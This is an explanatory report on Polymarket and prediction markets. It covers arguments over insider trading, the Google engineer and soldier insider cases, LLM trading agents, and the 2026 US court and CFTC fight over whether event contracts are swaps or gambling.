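Polymarket's 4% reward on positions in eligible markets would make up for most of the bank interest a sceptic gives up. If the reward covered a contract for the full four years, the sceptic would earn roughly what the bank pays and would start selling at little more than 2 cents. But the rate is variable, so nobody can count on it staying at 4% until 2031. Sceptics can also close their positions early if other traders come round to their view, which helps a little.

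### Krug's case for insiders

Staff at an AI company may know when a model will be ready and how well it has done in private tests, and Krug wants them to trade on that knowledge. In the Bankless interview, he gave the example of a market on which company will top a leaderboard at the end of the year. He said people at OpenAI and Anthropic should be able to bet on it because their trades would give him useful information. He thinks insider trading continues under a ban, but the profits go to people willing to break the law and the information reaches the price slowly.

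Krug also suggested, using the stock market as his example, that insiders as a group might take less from other investors if insider trading were legal. If only one or two people at a company dare to trade on a secret, they can keep buying at the old price until they run out of money. If all 500 people who know it may trade, they race each other and the price moves before anyone makes much. Krug called this a hypothesis and offered to help fund research on it, but granted that the debate was academic because people dislike how the idea sounds.

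The mechanism is plausible, but Krug did not count two costs. The first is that insiders widen the gap between the prices at which other traders can buy and sell. Suppose the fair price of a contract is 50 cents and one order in ten comes from an insider who knows the answer, while the other traders are equally likely to buy or sell. Then 55% of buyers will turn out to be right, so a dealer who sells to them must charge 55 cents to break even. For the same reason, the dealer can bid only 45 cents. Everyone else pays for that gap, including the hedge funds that Krug hopes will come once the markets are easier to trade in.

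Another drawback is that insiders may change the outcome. Krug would forbid athletes to bet on their own performance because they could fumble the ball on purpose. AI staff are more like those athletes than he acknowledged. A manager who had bet against the company could delay a launch until after the leaderboard check, and an engineer who had bet on it could submit a version tuned to please voters. Kalshi already bars people from trading contracts whose outcomes they can influence, according to K&L Gates' *2026 Mid-Year Prediction Market Report* (2026). Krug also has a financial interest in the question, since his firm owns part of an exchange that benefits from more trading.

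The podcast's host mentioned a rumour that a Google employee had bet on the release date of a Gemini model. Krug thought such an employee had probably broken an agreement with Google, because the information belonged to the company and the trades leaked it through the price. For shares, he suggested letting executives trade openly and paying their after-tax profits to all shareholders, perhaps with a bonus for the executive who corrected the price. He admitted this would be much harder to arrange and police on a prediction market.

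What Krug conceded is close to the legal definition of insider trading by misappropriation, which means trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its owner. In February 2026, the CFTC's enforcement staff warned that the ban on such trading applies to event contracts. One of their examples was an editor for a YouTube channel who had traded Kalshi contracts about the channel's videos. Kalshi took back $5,397.58 in profits, fined the editor another $15,000 and suspended the editor for two years.

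An employer could probably remove the breach by giving its staff permission to trade, but OpenAI forbids such trading. Wired reported in February 2026 that the company's rules bar staff from profiting from confidential information on prediction markets, and that it had dismissed an employee for using such information there. The article also cited the data firm Unusual Whales, which had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 wallets on OpenAI-related questions such as product release dates. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new wallets bet about $309,000 on the correct outcome. The new accounts and good timing are suspicious, but they do not prove that the traders worked at OpenAI or knew someone who did.

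### The Google engineer

On May 27, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed charges against Michele Spagnuolo, a Google security engineer living in Switzerland. They allege that he looked up confidential data behind Google's annual Year in Search rankings and used it to trade on Polymarket as AlphaRaccoon. The account risked about $2.75 million and made about $1.2 million between October 15 and December 4, 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The law firm K&L Gates counts at least 23 contracts among the trades. This was the office's second insider trading case over Polymarket trades, after one against a US soldier who had bet on the fall of Venezuela's president.

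His most profitable long shot was on the singer d4vd. Unchained reports that he spent $381.12 on Yes when the price implied a chance of about 0.2%, and made roughly $200,000. He spent most of the money on bets against famous people, including $613,000 against Pope Leo. Fortune (2026) describes a bet of $937,688 against Bianca Censori coming first, at an average implied probability of about 85%. The 85% was more likely the price of No than her chance of winning, as Fortune's wording suggests. At that price, the bet would have made about $165,000. If 85% had been her chance of winning, No would have cost 15 cents and the bet would have made $5.3 million, over four times the total profit alleged.

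Prosecutors stress in their complaint that Spagnuolo knew the outcome when the people trading against him did not, according to OPB's *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (2026). Early disclosure may have hurt Google too. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) summarises the alleged harm as lower user engagement, media interest and advertising revenue, and a less valuable launch.

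The case partly supports Krug's theory. Google told the Associated Press that the tool was available to all its employees, according to Courthouse News, so if betting had been legal and allowed, many of them might have competed to correct the price. But Krug's argument is weakest in cases like this, where the secret is trivial and the insider's profit comes directly from other traders. The public would have gained almost nothing from learning a few weeks early which celebrity topped a search ranking. The argument is stronger for the leaderboard market he had in mind, because early warning of a major AI release would be more useful to investors and to people who have to prepare for its effects.

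Staff rules did not prevent the alleged trades. The tool carried a "Google Confidential" banner, and Spagnuolo had certified that he understood the company's confidentiality and ethics policies. According to LexBlog, the CFTC alleges in its parallel civil complaint that he had also completed confidentiality training. Google placed him on leave. *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a similar problem outside technology companies.

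Spagnuolo faces one count each of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering, and the allegations remain unproven. He entered no plea at his first court appearance and was free on a $2.25 million bond, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). By mid-July he no longer worked at Google, and his lawyers had told a Manhattan judge about several defences they might use, according to Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*.

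Spagnuolo could contest the commodities charge. He lived in Switzerland, and Law360 explains that US derivatives law covers conduct abroad only if it has a "direct and significant" connection with, or effect on, US commerce. The charge also treats Polymarket's contracts as swaps, a class of derivative, but courts disagree about which event contracts are swaps. Law360's *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement* warns that federal power to bring such cases depends on the answer.

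### Machine traders

Computer programs can also bring information into a market, and unlike company insiders, they don't betray an employer by doing so. LLM agents are programs built on large language models that gather information and place trades by themselves. According to a paper from the London School of Economics, they were 12.1 percentage points more likely than humans to finish on the winning side of a market. That doesn't necessarily mean they forecast better, because a trader can raise that figure by buying favourites. For example, someone who buys only at 95 cents and wins 90% of the time loses an average of 5 cents a share.

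Della Vedova, who studied trading bots, found that they picked winners slightly less often than people but made money because they traded at better prices. Suppose a bot buys one share in each of 100 markets at an average of 46 cents and wins 49 times. It spends $46 and receives $49, a profit of $3. A person who buys the same number of shares at an average of 53 cents and wins 51 times loses $2. One way to get better prices is to post a bid and wait for a seller, which a bot can do all day in thousands of markets.

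The two results can both be true, because many bots contain no language model and winning often is different from making money. How a bot makes money matters to people who read the prices as forecasts. A bot that profits by waiting for impatient sellers narrows the gap between bids and asks but may use no information about the event, while an agent that reads the news and corrects a wrong price improves the forecast. *PolyBench* uses Polymarket data to test language models on both forecasting and trading. It gives them a market's rules, along with the news and the order book from the same moment.

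Buterin saw a public use for such agents before most of them existed. In his 2024 essay *From prediction markets to info finance*, he proposed starting with a fact that someone wants to know and then designing a market to find it out. This had always been difficult for small questions, because people won't spend an hour on research for a share of a tiny prize. Buterin argued that if someone offers $50 to get a market going, humans will ignore it, but thousands of AI traders will make their best guesses. An agent that can research a question for 10 cents will find it worthwhile to trade if it expects to make slightly more than that.

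This could help markets like the Arena contracts that had hardly traded and the congressional races where $100 can move the price. But many agents may run on the same few models and make the same mistakes, so a large number of trades could add little more information than one model's forecast. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.6, averaging the forecasts of a thousand agents cuts the typical error by less than a quarter compared with using one. If the errors were independent, averaging would cut it by about 97%.

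In February 2026 Buterin wrote on X that he was worried prediction markets were settling into an unhealthy business of sports bets and short-term bets on crypto prices, which people find exciting but society learns little from. He argued that informed traders can profit only if somebody else loses, and that an exchange that relies on naive customers for those losses has a reason to attract people with foolish opinions. He would prefer the money to come from people who use the contracts as insurance. For example, a company whose sales depend on a new AI model could buy contracts that pay if the launch is delayed. It would lose a little on average, as people do on most insurance, and the traders on the other side would make money by forecasting the launch date well.

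## Regulators, courts and the question of gambling

Most US states license and tax sports betting, while the federal government regulates derivatives. Polymarket's right to operate in the United States depends on whether its contracts are bets or derivatives. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) decided in 2022 that they were derivatives and fined the company. Polymarket now relies on the same classification to resist state regulation.

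### From fine to licence

On January 3, 2022, the CFTC fined Polymarket $1.4 million. The CFTC (2022) found that the company had offered more than 900 markets since June 2020, on questions such as whether Trump would win the 2020 election or whether Ethereum would be above $2,500 on a certain day. It classed these contracts as swaps, which only a registered exchange may offer, and Polymarket had never registered. The CFTC did not accuse the company of cheating its customers, and it reduced the fine in return for cooperation. Polymarket had to wind down the markets that broke the rules. It closed trading to Americans and continued operating abroad.

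Founders Fund therefore invested in an exchange that could not legally serve customers in its home country. In May 2024, days before Polymarket announced the round, the CFTC proposed to ban licensed exchanges from listing contracts that involve gaming. K&L Gates explains that the proposal defined gaming to include bets on elections and awards as well as sports. The ban would have kept Polymarket from offering its election markets in the United States under a licence, though it would not have applied directly to the company's offshore site. Krug says Founders Fund had committed its money in February or March, before the proposal appeared.

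The CFTC never adopted the ban. Kalshi beat the agency in court over election contracts later in 2024, and in February 2026 the CFTC's new chairman, Michael Selig, withdrew the proposal, which he called a "frolic into merit regulation", according to Bloomberg Law's *CFTC Withdraws Proposal Banning Prediction Market Sports Betting* (2026).

On November 13, 2024, eight days after the presidential election, FBI agents searched Coplan's home in New York and took his phone. Prosecutors were reportedly investigating whether Polymarket had let Americans trade despite the settlement. The company called the search political retribution by the outgoing administration. Krug told Bankless that the government had nothing concrete and that officials may have wanted a scapegoat for losing the election, though he granted that only the FBI knows the reason. Krug is not a neutral witness, and some Americans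 probably did get around the block, as prosecutors later accused one soldier of doing, but that would not prove that the company let them in.

The Justice Department and the CFTC ended their inquiries in July 2025 without bringing charges. Later that month, Polymarket announced that it had bought QCEX, a small exchange, for $112 million. QCEX was licensed as a designated contract market, which allowed it to list derivatives for the US public. Polymarket had lacked this licence, and used it to reopen to American customers in late 2025. The licence does not cover Polymarket's international site.

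Krug thinks that Coplan made "a really good expected value bet" on the law, but that if Harris had won, "it might have been very different". Her chance of winning averaged about 40% on Polymarket over the last month of the campaign, so Founders Fund's investment was partly a bet on the same election. A Harris victory would not have undone Kalshi's win in court, and the criminal inquiry might have ended without charges anyway. Her victory would probably have made more difference at the CFTC, which under Trump has sued several states to protect the exchanges.

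### Is a bet on a football match a swap?

Federal law defines a swap, in part, as a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A contract that pays if a company defaults on its debt clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether one that pays $1 if Detroit beats Chicago on Sunday does.

A win for Detroit may affect ticket sales, television audiences and sales at nearby bars. If any such link is enough, a contract on the game is a swap. In April 2026, a divided panel of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, found that Kalshi's sports contracts probably qualify as swaps and that New Jersey probably can't apply its gambling laws to them.

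In June, a federal judge in Michigan rejected the same position when Polymarket's US exchange tried to stop the state from enforcing its law against unlicensed sports betting. The judge held that a swap requires an "inherent connection with potential economic consequences", which sports contracts lack. On this view, the money bars take during a match is a side effect of the match, while a debt default is itself a financial event.

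Judge Colleen McMahon reached a similar conclusion in New York in November, in a case brought by Novig, another sports exchange. Novig had argued that businesses could use its contracts to hedge, but McMahon noted that it had not named any that did. She wrote that its customers were "ordinary people who want to bet on sports games for recreational purposes", according to *Kalshi Traders Doubting LSU Gets Banished From The SEC This Year* (2026), from the industry live blog InGame.

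Under the broad reading, a bet on Detroit with a state-licensed sportsbook would also be a swap, because it depends on the same match. Only registered exchanges may offer swaps to the public, as the CFTC told Polymarket in 2022, so every sportsbook in the country would be breaking federal law.

The CFTC tried to avoid this result in October 2026 with two rules. One excludes sportsbook bets and casino games from the definition of a swap, and the other, still a proposal, includes event contracts on sports, politics, culture and the weather. According to VitalLaw (2026), the agency made the exclusion because a bookmaker sets the price and the customer has to accept it, no clearing house takes over the bet to guarantee payment, and states and tribes have long regulated such bets as gambling.

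Polymarket's customers can sell their shares to each other before the event, while a bookmaker's customer can usually sell a bet back only to the bookmaker, if at all. But Congress defined a swap by the event that triggers the payment, and that event is the same for a share and a bet. McMahon saw no meaningful distinction between the products except how governments regulate them, so she gave the CFTC's rules little weight.

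The narrow reading also has problems. It relies on the word "inherent", which is not in the statutory phrase and which judges have inferred from the context. The reading also leaves other contracts in doubt. A contract on an election probably passes the test because elections can change taxes and tariffs, but a contract on the year's most searched celebrity probably fails.

### Whether federal law displaces state law

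A state may be able to ban a sports contract even if the contract is a swap. To challenge such bans, the exchanges rely on preemption, the rule that valid federal law displaces conflicting state law. They argue that Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps on licensed exchanges. A national order book may match a buyer in Ohio with a seller in Texas, and it could hardly function if either state could cancel the trade.

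In July 2026, a Michigan court ordered Kalshi to cancel certain trades involving state residents, and the CFTC then ordered Kalshi to honour them. According to K&L Gates, Kalshi reportedly told the court that it had already complied with the court's order when the CFTC intervened.

The states reply that they have always regulated gambling, and that Congress would have said so plainly if it had meant to take this power away in a law about derivatives. A federal judge in Ohio held in March that the law did not clearly override the state's rules on sports gambling.

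Both sides can also cite the same clause of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, which allows the CFTC to block contracts that involve war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal activity if they are contrary to the public interest. The exchanges can argue that Congress left decisions about gaming contracts to the CFTC. The states can answer that Congress wanted to keep gambling off derivatives exchanges and did not intend to give bookmakers a way around state law.

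The Third Circuit accepted the preemption argument and the Michigan judge rejected it. Both were ruling on preliminary injunctions, so neither decision is final. The Third Circuit found only that Kalshi had a reasonable chance of winning.

### Krug's definition of gambling

Krug thinks the legal definitions of gambling are "really bad", and in the Bankless interview he offered his own, which depends on how much of an advantage the house or the opponent has and whether the bettor has any edge. By his definition, he would be gambling if he played poker against excellent players, but they would not be. He thinks Théo, who had paid for his own poll, was not gambling, and he would have said the same if Trump had lost. He thinks someone who buys a five-leg parlay, a bet that pays only if five outcomes all happen, usually is gambling.

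Parlays are hard to profit from because the markup on each leg compounds. Suppose each of five independent legs has a 50% chance but costs 52.5 cents per dollar of payout. The parlay costs about 4.0 cents (0.525⁵ dollars) but is worth about 3.1 cents (0.5⁵ dollars), so the buyer loses about 22% of the stake on average.

By this test, much of the trading on Polymarket's US exchange looks like gambling. InGame reported that customers traded $229 million there in the first twelve hours of Election Day 2026, including $131 million on parlays and less than $20 million on politics. Traders also can't all have an edge. Théo needed people to take the other side of his bets, and unless they were hedging, many of them were gambling by Krug's definition.

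Courts can't use Krug's test because it gives different answers for two people holding the same contract. A judge has to decide whether a state may ban a product before anyone knows who will buy it. The definition of a swap depends on the event, not the trader's skill. Where state laws distinguish games of skill from games of chance, they classify the game rather than each player. McMahon did consider Novig's customers, but she asked whether they had a business risk to hedge, and Théo had none despite his edge.

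### The dispute in December 2026

Krug predicted in December 2025 that the Supreme Court would have to settle the dispute. He had asked several AI models for the prediction markets' chances of winning there, and their estimates ranged from 40% to 60%. Since then, most of the appeals courts to rule have sided with the states. The Ninth Circuit allowed Nevada to enforce its gambling laws in late August 2026, and the Sixth Circuit ruled for the states in the autumn. The Fourth Circuit sided with Maryland 2–1 on November 17, though the majority judges wrote separate opinions. The Second Circuit also refused Kalshi an injunction against New York and Connecticut.

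New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on September 2 to review its loss in the Third Circuit (Allyn, 2026, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*). Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia urged the justices to take the case (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). The Court has twice extended Kalshi's deadline to respond, most recently to December 7, according to CoinLab. Because the appeals courts are split, the justices will probably take up the question eventually, in this case or another.

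Wisconsin has sued Polymarket, and Polymarket sued Missouri on November 9. Sports made up more than four-fifths of Polymarket's trading by July 2026, so a victory for the states would threaten the main part of its US business. Election and AI markets might survive, but they would lose the sports fees that could help pay for them.

The CFTC has meanwhile been rewriting its own rules, which since 2011 have barred licensed exchanges from listing contracts that involve gaming or war. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), which the agency proposed in June, would have it judge such contracts case by case. K&L Gates explains that a contract on a player's touchdowns would count as gaming but one on attendance at the match would not, because attendance depends on people's decisions to buy tickets. Contracts on elections would not count as gaming either, though they would have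 under the 2024 proposal. Sports contracts could continue, but the CFTC would look unfavourably on those about injuries or referees' decisions. An exchange could start trading a contract before the CFTC had finished reviewing it and would not have to stop if the agency asked.

State regulators, members of Congress and addiction counsellors had wanted stricter rules, KEYT reported, and some critics wanted the minimum age raised from 18 to 21. On December 4, the CFTC approved a final rule that replaces the blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test, according to *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026).

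On November 5, the CFTC issued an advisory telling exchanges to drop geographic restrictions within 30 days. An exchange that a state has ordered to exclude its residents could then argue that it can't obey both the state and the CFTC. Peter Sanchez Guarda, a former CFTC lawyer, said exchanges facing state criminal charges might use this argument to get their cases into federal court, according to InGame. Nine Democratic senators demanded that the agency reverse the advisory, which they said conflicted with active court orders.

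Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so Selig can expect hostile hearings. Changing the law will be harder. Members had introduced at least 21 bills on prediction markets by August 2026, but none had got out of committee. The STOP Corrupt Bets Act would ban contracts on sports, elections, military action and government decisions, but it would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

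Several other countries have treated Polymarket as unlicensed gambling. The company blocked French users from trading in November 2024, after France's gambling regulator began examining it following Théo's bets. Singapore blocked the site in January 2025, and Romania blacklisted it that October. Romania's regulator reasoned that people who stake money against each other on a future event are gambling, whether they pay in lei or crypto. The CFTC draws nearly the opposite conclusion, because it treats trading between customers at market prices as a sign that a contract is a derivative.

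### The soldier who bet on Maduro's capture

On April 23, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed a five-count indictment against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army special forces soldier. They allege that he helped plan the mission that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. In the week before the mission, he allegedly spent about $33,934 on Polymarket contracts, including one on Maduro being out by January 31, and he made about $409,881. If he held the contracts until they paid, his average price was roughly 8 cents a contract.

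Prosecutors are relying on misappropriation, as in the Google case, but also on a rule that bans government employees from trading derivatives on secrets they learn at work. Lawyers call it the "Eddie Murphy rule", after the star of the film *Trading Places*. The CFTC filed a parallel civil suit. The accusations were still unproven when K&L Gates reviewed the case in late August.

The case shows a risk that Krug left out when he argued for letting insiders trade. If a soldier's purchases push up the price of a contract on an attack, the target may notice and prepare. The more the price reveals, the greater the danger to the troops. The CFTC's June proposal treated contracts on war as very likely to be contrary to the public interest, but its rules for licensed exchanges do not bind the offshore site, which Van Dyke allegedly reached through a VPN.

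### Staged wins and the president's son

In June 2026, the financial press reported that the CFTC was investigating prediction markets over videos of fake wins. The companies had reportedly paid influencers to film the videos without the required disclosures. On June 26, a consumer group sued Polymarket in the District of Columbia, alleging that some of the videos used a fake version of its site and that the company targeted college students. These claims were also unproven in late August. If they are true, the company was persuading people with no edge that winning is easy, which is hard to reconcile with its claim to be a source of information. Gayed reported that on December 3 the CFTC proposed strict rules on retail advertising.

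Donald Trump Jr.'s role raises a conflict of interest because his firm, 1789 Capital, owns a stake in Polymarket, which his father's administration regulates. The CFTC and the Justice Department have sued Arizona, Illinois, New York and other states to stop them from applying gambling laws to the exchanges. If the lawsuits succeed, that stake will probably be worth more. A spokesman has said that Trump Jr. does not deal with the federal government for companies he invests in or advises, and Coplan denies having bought protection.

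The federal inquiries ended a month before 1789 Capital invested, so the investment could have bought that outcome only through an earlier understanding, and no public evidence of one has emerged. Even without such an understanding, there is a conflict of interest, because the president appoints the CFTC's chairman and the president's son profits if the agency's policies help Polymarket.

Trump Jr. also advised Kalshi for more than a year while his firm owned part of Polymarket, Kalshi's main rival. In November 2026, days after the midterms, a Kalshi spokesperson told Bloomberg that he and the company had "mutually agreed" to end the advisory arrangement because of that investment.
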